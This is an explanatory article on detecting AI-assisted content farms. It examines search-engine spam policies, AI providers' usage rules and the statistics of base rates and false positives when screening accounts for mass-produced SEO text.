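# Recognising content-farm production when each writing request looks ordinary

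## What a content farm is and why one request does not reveal it

A content farm is a website, or a group of websites with one owner, that publishes large amounts of cheap text, mainly to attract visitors from search engines and earn money from them. Content farms once hired people to write this text, but many now use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company that runs the assistant (the provider) may want to know when this happens. However, a farm can request its text one piece at a time, and each request looks like ordinary copywriting.

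Three different people could ask for an 800-word article on descaling a kettle. The owner of a kitchenware shop could want it because customers keep bringing back kettles full of limescale. A freelance copywriter could ask for it on the shop's behalf. The operator of 300 websites could want it because "how to descale a kettle" is line 212 in a spreadsheet of household questions, each of which will become a page with advertisements around it. All three could send the same words, and the same article would satisfy them all.

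A request for a kettle blurb could likewise come from a shop owner who stocks the kettle, a copywriter whose client does, or a content-farm operator filling a "best kettles" page with products that nobody on the staff has handled. A request for ten keywords could come from a plumber who wants to know what people nearby type when a pipe bursts, or from someone planning sixty near-identical pages, one per town, that all lead to a single booking form. Google calls publishing such pages doorway abuse and forbids it in its spam policies.

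An interest in search traffic does not identify a content-farm operator either. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means trying to make a page rank higher in search results. Most of it is legitimate, and shops, charities and newspapers all do it.

### How a content farm earns money

A content farm earns money from visitors who find its pages through a search engine. A page may carry advertising, or it may link to a shop that pays the farm an affiliate commission, a share of the price if the visitor buys something.

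Software sells and places much of online advertising, so advertisers often don't know which sites their money reaches. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* describes "made for advertising" pages, which exist to collect this money. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 141 well-known brands advertising on such pages over two months. One farm published an invented story about Coca-Cola and the Super Bowl, and ads from Expedia and AT&T ran on the site.

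Many honest sites depend on the same income. In its rater guidelines, Google (2025) tells the people who grade search results that many websites need advertising to pay for what they publish, and that ads alone do not justify the lowest grade. Its spam policies also allow affiliate links if the site marks them properly.

Content farms are economically distinctive because each page needs to earn very little. A test by Mark Williams-Cook, who co-owns a search agency, shows the scale. He described it in Search Engine Land's *Google’s shifting approach to AI content*. He bought a new domain and collected the names of 10,000 video games from the online shop Steam. A keyword tool gave him the questions people ask about each game, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the answers. A script then made a page for each game. The work took a few hours. At its peak, the site drew a little over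 100 clicks a day from Google, and more from Bing.

A hundred clicks a day across 10,000 pages is one visit per page every hundred days. Williams-Cook ran no ads, but suppose that each visit had earned two cents. A page would then bring in about seven cents a year. If a writer had charged $20 for it, the page would need some 270 years to pay that back. If a model had written it for a tenth of a cent, it would need five days. (The prices are assumptions for illustration; only the traffic is real.)

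Cheap text also limits the loss when a site is caught. Google cut the test site's traffic by a quarter after about four months, and a month later stopped sending it any visitors. That would ruin a business that had paid for 10,000 articles, but on the figures above, a machine-written site would have covered its writing costs long before, and its owner could start another. A site can also lose advertising, since Google's publisher rules bar Google-served ads from pages that break its spam policies (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). Enforcement is incomplete, though, and The Decoder reports that farms still appear in Google News and Google Discover.

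Content farms are older than language models, and the early ones relied on human writers. In January 2011 Matt Cutts, then head of Google's webspam team, wrote that people were asking for stronger action against content farms. Google's Panda update to its ranking followed the next month, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Google's definition and how it changed

Because a farm depends on search visits, Google's rules decide much of its fate. Google's name for what a farm does is scaled content abuse: turning out pages in large numbers with "the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings", and not to help the people who read them. The typical case is a mass of unoriginal text with little or no value to readers, "no matter how it's created". Google gives five examples:

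- using generative AI to make many pages without adding value
- scraping other sites' material and rewording or translating it by machine
- stitching together passages from different pages
- spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is
- publishing pages full of search keywords that make little sense to a reader

An older Google rule covered only what the company called automatically generated content. Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content* records the wording as of April 2022. Google reserved the right to act against program-generated text intended to manipulate rankings rather than help users. One of the rule's now-dated examples was text from Markov chains, a simple technique that picks each word based on the few words before it. That month, John Mueller of Google said the rule covered AI-written text.

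The rule already took purpose into account, though many people took Mueller to mean that all AI text was spam. Google added the words about intent to its summary guidelines a few days later, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines* (2022) noted that the detailed page had included them for years. In February 2023, Google (2023) said that appropriate use of AI broke no rule, but that automation aimed mainly at rankings did. It added that nobody would have thought it reasonable to ban human writing in response to the human-written content farms of a decade earlier.

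The old rule applied only to content that had a bad purpose and was written by a machine. In March 2024 Google dropped the second condition. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that producers had become more sophisticated, and that it was no longer always clear whether a poor page had been made by automation alone. Since then, whether a site breaks the rule has depended on its purpose, even if freelancers wrote all of it or a model did.

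Google updated its raters' guidelines in January 2025, adding eleven pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2025) reported that the guidelines now used the term "generative AI" for the first time. Google uses raters' grades to check how well its ranking systems work, and the grades do not directly move sites up or down. In the September 2025 edition, Google tells raters to give the lowest grade when they strongly suspect scaled content abuse "after looking at several pages on the website", even if they cannot tell whether AI was involved. It adds that the use of AI tools does not by itself determine the grade.

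Google released four spam updates in 2026. On 15 May that year, it also stated that its spam policies cover the AI-written answers it now shows in search. Google's *Latest documentation updates* lists this as a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) likewise found that it extended existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. A farm that now seeks citations in AI answers instead of clicks therefore falls under the same definition.

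On 1 October Google revised its guidance on AI content. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* found three new sentences and one reworded line, though SEO specialists spoke of a rewrite. Google now warns that models can get facts wrong and calls it critical that a person check all AI-generated content before publication. Companion edits to its general advice for publishers probably matter more for content farms. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, that advice now classes using AI to produce large amounts of text without oversight or curation as "little to no effort". Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* reported that Google also now describes invented authors with AI-generated portraits and false credentials as deception.

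### What a single request leaves out

Under this definition, whether pages count as abuse depends on their purpose, their number and their value to readers. A request for an article about kettles does not show any of these.

A single request does not reveal its purpose, which depends on what the sender plans to do with the text. It also does not reveal the number of requests, because it reads the same whether it is the sender's only one or the nine-thousandth. There is also no official threshold to compare that number with. Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the policy, and that volume alone does not violate it.

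The assistant can judge the article it has just written but not the full value of the page, which depends partly on what happens afterwards. The shop owner may add photographs of her own kettles and correct the amount of vinegar, while the operator may publish the draft unread. In its October guidance, Google places the effort in checking and curating after the model has finished. Value also depends on what is already on the web. In its guidelines for raters, Google compares a page with others on the same topic, and an accurate article on descaling may add nothing to the hundreds that exist.

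Google's raters have much more evidence than a single request provides. They see the finished page with its layout, advertisements and supposed author, and Google still tells them to open several more pages before they decide. Even that can fail when an operator has split the work across many sites so that each looks modest. A careless operator may reveal the scale of the work by pasting the whole list of sixty towns into a request, but each article can be requested without it.

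### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI wrote a text, whether someone produced it in bulk, and whether it is meant to manipulate search rankings are separate questions that arguments about content farms tend to conflate. AI wrote the shop owner's kettle article, but the article was neither produced in bulk nor meant to manipulate rankings. The farms of 2011 produced articles in bulk to manipulate rankings, but people wrote them. Machines produce weather forecasts and sports scores in enormous numbers without aiming to manipulate rankings, and Google (2023) gives these as examples of helpful automation.

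Sometimes all three answers are yes, and the people involved say so. In 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Rijo recounts that Ward claimed 3.6 million visits, and that Causal's traffic then fell by more than two thirds between early October and mid-December. Yet a request for any one of those articles would have been a request for spreadsheet help.

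Purpose is usually harder to establish. In November 2026 Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Answers AI-Generated Pages Scaled Content Abuse In Google Search* reported that Google had indexed more than six million Facebook pages on which AI summarises public posts about a topic. Nobody disputes the scale or that AI wrote the pages. The SEO specialist Glenn Gabe called them scaled content abuse "for sure". They could also be seen as a guide to what people have posted, and the number of pages does not show which interpretation is right.

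People often mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another. An AI-text detector can at best establish who or what wrote a text, and a count of requests is evidence of volume. NewsGuard, which lists more than 3,000 AI content farms, includes a site when a significant share of its text is AI-generated, the site does not disclose this, and the layout suggests that human journalists wrote it. These criteria test who or what wrote the text and whether the site is honest about it. They do not establish that a site exists to manipulate search rankings, though many on the list may well do so.

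### The assistant's view and the provider's

The assistant sees only the current conversation and any instructions that came with it. The provider can compare requests across conversations and accounts, so it can look for scale signals, which are evidence of bulk production such as volume, repeated prompt structure, timing and links between accounts. Some customers type into a chat window, while others use the API, which lets their own software send requests, often in large numbers and with no person typing.

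Google already expects something similar of companies that host other people's pages. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its advice on preventing user-generated spam to tools that let users publish generated content. The operator of such a tool can examine activity across all its users, much as a provider can across its accounts.

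The assistant sees line 212 of the spreadsheet only as a question about a kettle. The provider may also be able to see lines 1 to 211, which repeat the same instructions with a different household object in each. That is good evidence of bulk production, but a retailer with 5,000 products would send 5,000 requests for blurbs in the same way.

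## What providers' published rules say about mass-produced writing

AI providers publish two kinds of rules that are relevant to content farms. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and providers enforce them by taking action against accounts. Other documents describe how the assistant should respond to requests.

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not limit how many articles a customer may generate. All three policies forbid spam without defining it.

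### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its model Claude, including through an authorised reseller or another company's product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the company's own AI products. The table shows how the policies' main rules would apply to a customer who orders thousands of SEO articles from one paid account.

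| Rule | What decides a breach | Do bulk SEO articles from one account break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "generation or distribution of spam" | The kind of text and how it spreads | Only if "spam" includes web pages made for rankings |
| Anthropic: fake reviews, personas and outlets | A purpose, to mislead | Only if the articles have invented authors or reviewers |
| Anthropic: networks of "ostensibly independent" websites | A purpose, to hide a common source | Not on one openly owned site |
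| Anthropic: multiple accounts | The way a customer uses accounts | No |
| OpenAI: "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Mostly a purpose | Only if they deceive readers or count as spam |
| Google: "Spam, phishing, or malware" | What the text helps to do | Probably, if they meet Google Search's definition of spam |
| Google: claiming that only a human made the content | A purpose, to deceive | Only if the site makes that claim |

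Whether a ban on spam covers a content farm depends on what "spam" means. In its older sense, the word means unsolicited bulk messages, which excludes articles on a customer's own website. Google Search also uses it for pages, including those it classes as scaled content abuse. Google's AI policy lists spam with phishing and malware under a heading about security, which suggests that it means messages. However, the previous version had a broader ban on "promoting or facilitating the generation or distribution of spam", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features*. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement. The new heading therefore probably did not narrow the ban, and a farm that used Google's models would struggle to argue that "spam"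 means something different in the AI policy than in Search.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret. Anthropic also forbids behaviour that circumvents the "terms of other platforms or services". This arguably covers flooding Google's index, but it is debatable whether Google's spam policies are "terms", because they set out when Google will demote or remove a page, and a site owner need not have agreed to them.

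Anthropic's rules on deception are more specific. They forbid customers from spreading content through seemingly unrelated sites to hide a common source, and from planting content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence" in sources that search engines and AI systems use. The operator of 300 websites would break these rules by presenting the sites as separate publications, but a publisher that put its own name on 10,000 thin articles would not, even if the text were the same.

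Fake reviews look more like a forbidden kind of text, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed them as an example of "deceptive or misleading digital content". Anthropic now lists them among the ways of misleading people about who is speaking. Under either classification, whether a kettle review is fake depends on whether the supposed buyer exists. OpenAI names fake reviews in its *Commerce policies*, which bind merchants who sell through ChatGPT, and fake testimonials in its *Political campaigning restrictions*. Other fake reviews fall under OpenAI's general ban on deceit. Google's AI policy likewise has only a general ban on "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions".

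Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a usage policy rule about coordinating accounts. Customers may not create several accounts to avoid detection, or to send "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate our Usage Policy". The word "otherwise" means that similarity alone is not a violation, so a retailer can send 5,000 requests that differ only in the product's name without breaking the rule. Anthropic separately bans automation used for "spammy behavior", which is as vague a term as "spam".

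Anthropic's 2024 policy came closer to regulating mass publication. It classed automatically generating and publishing content as a high-risk use, so customers had to disclose that they used AI. A qualified professional also had to review any advice or recommendations that directly affected individuals, but Anthropic only encouraged review of other content. The current list of high-risk uses does not include publishing.

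### When OpenAI approved applications in advance

Companies usually enforce these policies after a customer has started using the model, but OpenAI at first reviewed developers' GPT-3 products before launch. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's current policies outlines this practice. In February 2021, the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. The following month, it added detailed requirements for uses judged case by case. In January 2022, it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article writing, so it evidently had separate rules for products that a content farm might use.

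In October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch applications without waiting for approval, as long as they followed its policies. On 9 November it also stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and said it would instead look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

Advance review was useful because it made developers explain what their product was for, which no single writing request does. But reviewers approved the product, not the articles people later wrote with it, so a legitimate copywriting tool could pass and then be used by a content farm. Every developer also had to wait, including the many whose products posed no problem.

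OpenAI's November 2026 policies brought back advance approval, but only for companies that give third parties direct access to its models. Using the models to power an application's own features does not by itself trigger the requirement, so most AI writing tools would probably not need approval.

### Guidance for the assistant

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It relies mainly on Claude's judgement. Its few absolute prohibitions concern dangers such as mass-casualty weapons, and none applies to marketing copy. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

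Claude usually cannot verify what people tell it about themselves, but Anthropic still wants it to consider the reasons they give, because a reason can make an innocent or a malicious interpretation more likely. Someone who lies to get help also takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. Businesses that build on the API should get the benefit of the doubt when they give an unusual instruction that a legitimate company might plausibly need, but less of it as the potential harm grows.

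Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Claude cannot tell them apart, so its reply is in effect a policy for all of them, and it should choose the policy that works best for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. It can help with others even if most senders mean ill, because the harm is small or the honest senders benefit greatly.

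A request may harm people outside the conversation. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh how likely and severe that harm is, whether it is reversible, and how many people it affects. Claude should also consider whether the information is freely available, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or help someone else cause it. It should weigh these factors against the value of the work, including its economic value, and should never assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

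In its counterpart, the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey developers and users unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts or the request falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a limited, safe answer. The highest-ranking rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine this order of authority. OpenAI also rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", but this is part of a commitment about human autonomy and civic life, and applying it to search rankings would stretch its meaning.

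The Model Spec also says that when a request arrives through the API, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its output relates to what that person sees. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes as concerning teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, and mention no change to these passages.

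OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

### Applying the guidance to the kettle article

An assistant that follows Anthropic's guidance would consider everyone who might ask for the kettle article, from the shop owner to the content-farm operator, and what would happen if the sender were the operator. The web would gain one more page that adds little, and a reader might waste a minute on it, but the operator could easily have got the article from another model. Honest senders would get something useful, so the assistant should write the article.

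Counting the people who make a type of request gives a different picture from counting the messages, because a content farm sends far more messages than an ordinary user. Suppose that 99 people each send one request for a household article and one farm operator sends 1,000. The operator sent 1,000 of the 1,099 messages, or 91%. An assistant that knew this should conclude that any particular request probably came from the farm. Yet refusing every request would turn away 99 ordinary users to stop one operator.

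Treating a reply as a policy also increases the harm the assistant has to consider, because it is in effect deciding about all of the operator's 1,000 pages. Together, they could push better pages down the search results. Still, each page does little damage, and a search engine can demote the whole site. Anthropic's reasoning therefore seems to permit the work even if most requests come from people with poor motives.

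Under the Model Spec the route is shorter. A kettle article is not dangerous or illegal, so the model should follow the instruction.

### Applying it to 200 city pages

Now suppose a user pastes in a list of 200 towns and asks for a page about emergency plumbing in each, with only the town's name changed. This time the assistant can see the bulk production. It can also see some evidence of purpose, because 200 near-identical pages give a reader no more information than one page listing the towns would. They may well be what Google calls doorway abuse.

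The request could still plausibly come from a franchise with a branch in every town, a regional firm that sends vans to all of them, or a lead seller that employs no plumbers and sells each call to whoever pays most. The assistant cannot check a user's claim that the company has 200 branches, but the claim makes a franchise more likely and, if false, shifts some responsibility to the user.

The potential harm is greater than with the kettle. Someone with a burst pipe may think they are calling a local firm, and real local plumbers may lose business. Neither has agreed to this. But the losses are mostly money and time, and they depend on what the user does with the pages. Anthropic's guidance therefore seems to favour helping, while warning the user that Google may penalise the pages. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want, and this user presumably wants visitors.

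The answer changes if the user also asks for a different company name and an invented local owner on every page. Anthropic does not want Claude to produce deceptive material, and its usage policy forbids fake organisations meant to mislead people about who is behind them. Claude should decline that part of the request. The constitution gives a starker example of context changing an answer, in which Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants to kill their sister with it. The objection to the plumbing pages is the deception, so it would apply even to a single page with an invented owner.

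OpenAI's Model Spec again defaults to following instructions, and repetitive copy is far from the harms that its highest-ranking rules address. However, inventing local businesses might break consumer-protection law, in which case OpenAI's rule against lawbreaking would apply.

A user can avoid this scrutiny by asking for the 200 pages in 200 separate conversations. Anthropic suggests that thinking about responses as policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This works when the pieces are unusual. Few honest people need a particular step in making a nerve agent, so a policy of refusing to explain it affects few of them. But an honest plumber would ask for the same page about emergency plumbing in their town as a content farm would, so any policy that refuses the content farm's request would also refuse the plumber's.

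### Dividing the work between provider and assistant

Applying the rules on accounts therefore requires information that the assistant does not have. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that the company can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and it tells Claude not to act as though it were the last line of defence.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* similarly separates the model's behavior from users' misuse of its answers. In one example, a user who claims to run a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods, and the ideal response is to list them. If the user misuses the answer, OpenAI treats this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". The misuse falls under its usage policies, and the company may act against the user's account.

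There are good practical reasons to leave content farms to the provider too. The provider sees far more requests and can respond in stages. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination. OpenAI accepts appeals, and so does Google, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. An assistant deciding whether to refuse can only guess from one message, and the content farm's operator can rephrase the request or open a new conversation. Honest businesses would also find its mistakes hard to plan around. For example, a retailer who runs 5,000 product blurbs overnight could find in the morning that the assistant had wrongly refused some of them.

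But the provider can miss things too. An operator can split the work between several providers, and then none of them sees the total. Monitoring may also catch a farm only after it has published thousands of pages, whereas the assistant reads each request before writing anything. If a request openly asks for invented owners or fake reviews, it makes little sense for the assistant to write them and hope that somebody examines the account later.

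The case for some judgement by the assistant grows stronger as assistants take on longer jobs. Anthropic notes that Claude works with increasing autonomy on tasks with many steps. An assistant might open the spreadsheet of household questions, write every article and upload them to 300 websites under different names. This work would reveal the scale of the operation and much of its purpose. The reasons for deferring to the provider rest mainly on the assistant's limited information, so they are much weaker here.

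The assistant can reasonably act on deception it can see in its context, while the provider looks for volume and links between accounts. The assistant should not try to guess how many other requests a sender has made. The provider can count them, but a large number is not a violation in itself under these policies, so the provider also needs evidence of how the customer uses the text.

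## What one request can show, and what many can

A provider can count an account's requests, but it has to infer what they are for. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change such an estimate. It is simplest with odds. If 1 account in 100 belongs to a content farm (the base rate), the odds that a given account is a farm are 1 to 99. The rule is then one multiplication:

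odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among farms than among honest accounts.

### One request

Many requests for web articles follow a template with a target keyword, a word count and a list of headings. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 1% of accounts are farms, and that 40% of farm requests and 20% of honest requests use such a template. The likelihood ratio is 2, so one templated request moves the odds that the account is a farm from 1:99 to 2:99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%.

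Even a much more distinctive feature, 20 times as common among farms as among honest users, would raise the odds that an account is a farm only to 20:99. That is a probability of about 17%, so about five in six accounts that showed the feature would still be honest. If farms and honest users send the plain kettle request equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the estimate.

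The 1% is the farms' share of accounts. Their share of messages is larger, so an assistant judging a single message should start from a higher figure, though it rarely knows what that figure is.

### Why ten requests are not ten pieces of evidence

The provider can wait for more requests. If ten arrive with the same template and each doubles the odds, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99. That is a probability of about 91%, which looks like a strong case against the account.

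The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether an account is a farm, seeing one of its requests doesn't help us predict the next. Requests from a real account aren't independent in this way, because people repeat what they have done before. An honest agency that has written a template, for example, uses it every time.

Suppose instead that 20% of honest accounts and 40% of farms always use the template, and the rest never do. The figures for a single request are the same as before. But now 40% of farms and 20% of honest accounts would send ten templated requests in a row, so the likelihood ratio is still 2 and the probability that the account is a farm is still about 2%. The first request already shows that the account uses the template, so the other nine add no evidence.

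Repetition can even be good evidence that an account is honest. Suppose farm operators know the provider looks for it and vary their prompts so that each request has a 40% chance of using the template. A farm would then use the template ten times in a row about once in 10,000 tries, while a fifth of honest accounts would still do so routinely. Real farms presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, so a provider has to measure how often farms and honest accounts each produce such a run, rather than work out the value of ten requests from the value of one.

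Software that multiplies evidence as if it were independent is called a naive Bayes classifier. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) shows that when one feature is an exact copy of another, the classifier counts the same information twice and the remaining features lose influence. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) adds that the probabilities from such classifiers are usually too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases in the right order. A provider could therefore use the 91% to decide which accounts to examine first, but should not conclude that 91 in 100 of them are farms.

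AI-text detectors have a similar problem with websites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that one detector's false positives cluster within domains, which is consistent with the detector reacting to a site's page template rather than its writing. Fifty flagged pages from one site may therefore all result from the same error.

Request volume is still useful evidence. Suppose that 80% of farms and 2% of honest accounts send more than 1,000 requests a month. Exceeding that threshold multiplies the odds that an account is a farm by 40, which raises the probability from 1% to about 29%. Most of that gain comes from ruling out people who write the occasional article. The remaining accounts are farms, retailers, agencies and writing tools. They all send many requests, so another thousand may do little to separate them.

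Acting on any single flag is the opposite mistake, and it also puts busy honest accounts at risk. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest requests and its errors are independent, an honest user has about a 10% chance of at least one flag in ten requests and a 63% chance in a hundred. After a thousand, a flag is almost certain. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports this effect for two commercial text detectors. Their false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT were very low, but rose when the researchers counted by applicant rather than by essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

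*Let Them Steal* (2026) raises the same worry about a defence against people who copy a model by questioning it, noting that errors measured per query may understate the risk to heavy honest users. In its simulations, the defence never wrongly triggered, even on someone cramming for an exam with rapid requests for definitions. But the 95th percentile of that user's suspicion score was 0.57, close to the 0.6 at which the defence acts.

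### Evidence about purpose

More templates and requests mostly add evidence of bulk production. To learn about its purpose, the provider needs signals that separate a farm from an honest account of the same size. Four possible signals are many unrelated sites, no facts about the product, no edits, and linked accounts, though each has an innocent explanation.

One account may write for sites about kettles, dog training and mortgages. Google (2022) lists warning signs that a publisher is writing for search engines first, including producing lots of content on different topics in the hope that some of it ranks. But an agency with thirty clients also covers thirty topics, and so may a freelancer. Google's spam policies on third-party content describe a freelancer who writes a cooking section for a news site and supplies similar material to other publications. Google says it would be unlikely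 to act, because the work is original, carries the writer's name and has editorial oversight. An AI provider may see that an account serves many sites without seeing whether the work meets those conditions.

Missing facts are perhaps more informative. A shop owner who wants a blurb for a kettle can give its capacity, its wattage and customers' frequent complaint about the lid. A farm operator who has never handled the kettle may supply only its name. But a retailer may also leave out the specifications because its own software will add them later, or a copywriter may want a rough draft before the client sends the details.

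A farm that publishes drafts without reading them has no reason to ask for changes, so its conversations tend to stop after the first answer. Conversations also tend to stop there when a careful editor rewrites half the draft in a word processor, where the provider can't see the changes.

Several accounts may share a payment card, an internet address or a daily pattern of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how much such links can reveal. It describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, "may seem benign on its own", but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff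 at one of the companies, which gave evidence of who was asking that counting prompts could not. The accounts of a marketing firm's twelve employees would also look linked, on a smaller scale, if the firm paid for them all with one company card.

Four innocent explanations can be plausible at once because a single explanation can cover them all. An agency has many clients, writes from thin briefs, edits elsewhere and pays for its staff's accounts together.

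Suppose that 80% of farms and 20% of honest accounts show each of the four signals. If the signals are independent, seeing all four multiplies the odds that an account is a farm by 256, which raises a 1% base rate to 72%. Now suppose that 1 honest account in 100 is an agency that shows all four. Then more than 1% of honest accounts show all four, rather than the 0.16% that independence implies, and the probability that such an account is a farm falls below 30%.

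An AI agent made this mistake in Meta's work on hijacked advertising accounts. Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, gave the agent tools for looking up an account's history, payments and business links. One of its four recurring errors was mistaking an honest agency with clients in many industries for a hijacked account.

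The most useful signals are requests that agencies rarely make, such as an instruction to give every site a different invented owner. Another is a request to rewrite the same article forty times "so nobody can tell they're related", though a franchise might simply want its branches' pages to differ. Such requests can indicate deception, which is better evidence of an operation's purpose than any measure of its size.

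### Screening a million accounts

Suppose a provider combines its signals into an automatic check and runs it on 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are farms. The check catches 90% of the farms. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farms correctly flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
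| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 82% |
| Farms missed | 500 | 500 |

There are 199 honest accounts for every farm, so a check that catches 90% of farms and wrongly flags about 1% of honest accounts is wrong about more than two thirds of the accounts it flags. Out of 200,000 accounts, it would flag 900 farms and about 1,990 honest accounts.

Catching more farms would barely improve the share of flags that are correct, which would rise only from 31% to 33% if the check found all 5,000 and kept its 1% false positive rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. In his example, a network logs a million records a day, and two attacks leave traces in 20 of them. Even if the software recognises every trace, it must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records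 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. He expected the person on duty to stop paying attention to the alarms long before the share fell that low.

Tests on balanced samples hide how many flags would be wrong when harmful messages are rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, using synthetic examples, about half of them harmful. On the English examples of social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), the service caught 92.5% of harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of flags would be correct at the same two rates. Tuzhykov's own figure is 8.3%, a cautious lower bound that allows for the small sample.

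Results can also be poor because the cases are difficult, even when targets are less rare. In the Meta study, attackers had hijacked about 15% of the accounts, a far higher share than in the content-farm example, but the researchers had chosen accounts that were hard to judge. The agent caught 92% of the hijacked accounts, but only a quarter of its flags were correct. Palma and colleagues then kept the agent's evidence but used a set of learned rules and probabilities to make the decision. This removed 97 of the 138 false positives but also missed 13 hijacked accounts that the agent had caught. The share of correct flags rose to 45%.

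An average false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Tuzhykov wrote some harmless messages by removing only the harmful part of a harmful one. The service flagged 5.8% of these across all languages, and none of the 99 harmless messages on unrelated everyday subjects. A check for content farms would probably make most of its errors on agencies and large retailers. If 20,000 of the 995,000 honest accounts are such businesses, and they receive 9,000 of the 9,950 wrong flags, the overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the rate for these businesses is 45%.

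The base rate also varies between groups of customers. If farms made up 5% of the accounts on a cheap plan, 83% of the accounts flagged there by the check with a 1% false positive rate would be farms, compared with 31% in the whole population. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Using it here assumes that both farms and honest users on the cheap plan behave like their counterparts elsewhere, which a provider would have to verify.

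An account the check does not flag is very likely honest. In the example, about 1 in 2,000 unflagged accounts is a farm. The check is therefore useful for ruling accounts out, and a flag is best treated as a reason to look further.

### How sure the provider must be before it acts

Whether 31% or 82% is high enough depends on what action the provider would take. Let p be the probability that an account is a farm, C_wrong the harm from acting against an honest user, and C_miss the harm from failing to act against a farm.

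If the provider acts, it makes a mistake only when the account is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the account is a farm, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is better when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_wrong, which rearranges to:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose that a wrongful suspension does 20 times as much harm as a missed farm. The threshold for suspension is then 20/21, so the provider should suspend an account only if it is more than 95% sure. If asking an honest user a clarifying question does a tenth as much harm as a missed farm, the threshold for asking is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The account that scored 31% is above the threshold for a question but far below the one for suspension, so the provider should ask a question and not suspend it.

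Elkan derives the same threshold from a general table of costs, and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors have used the idea since 1980. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability because delay can kill, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

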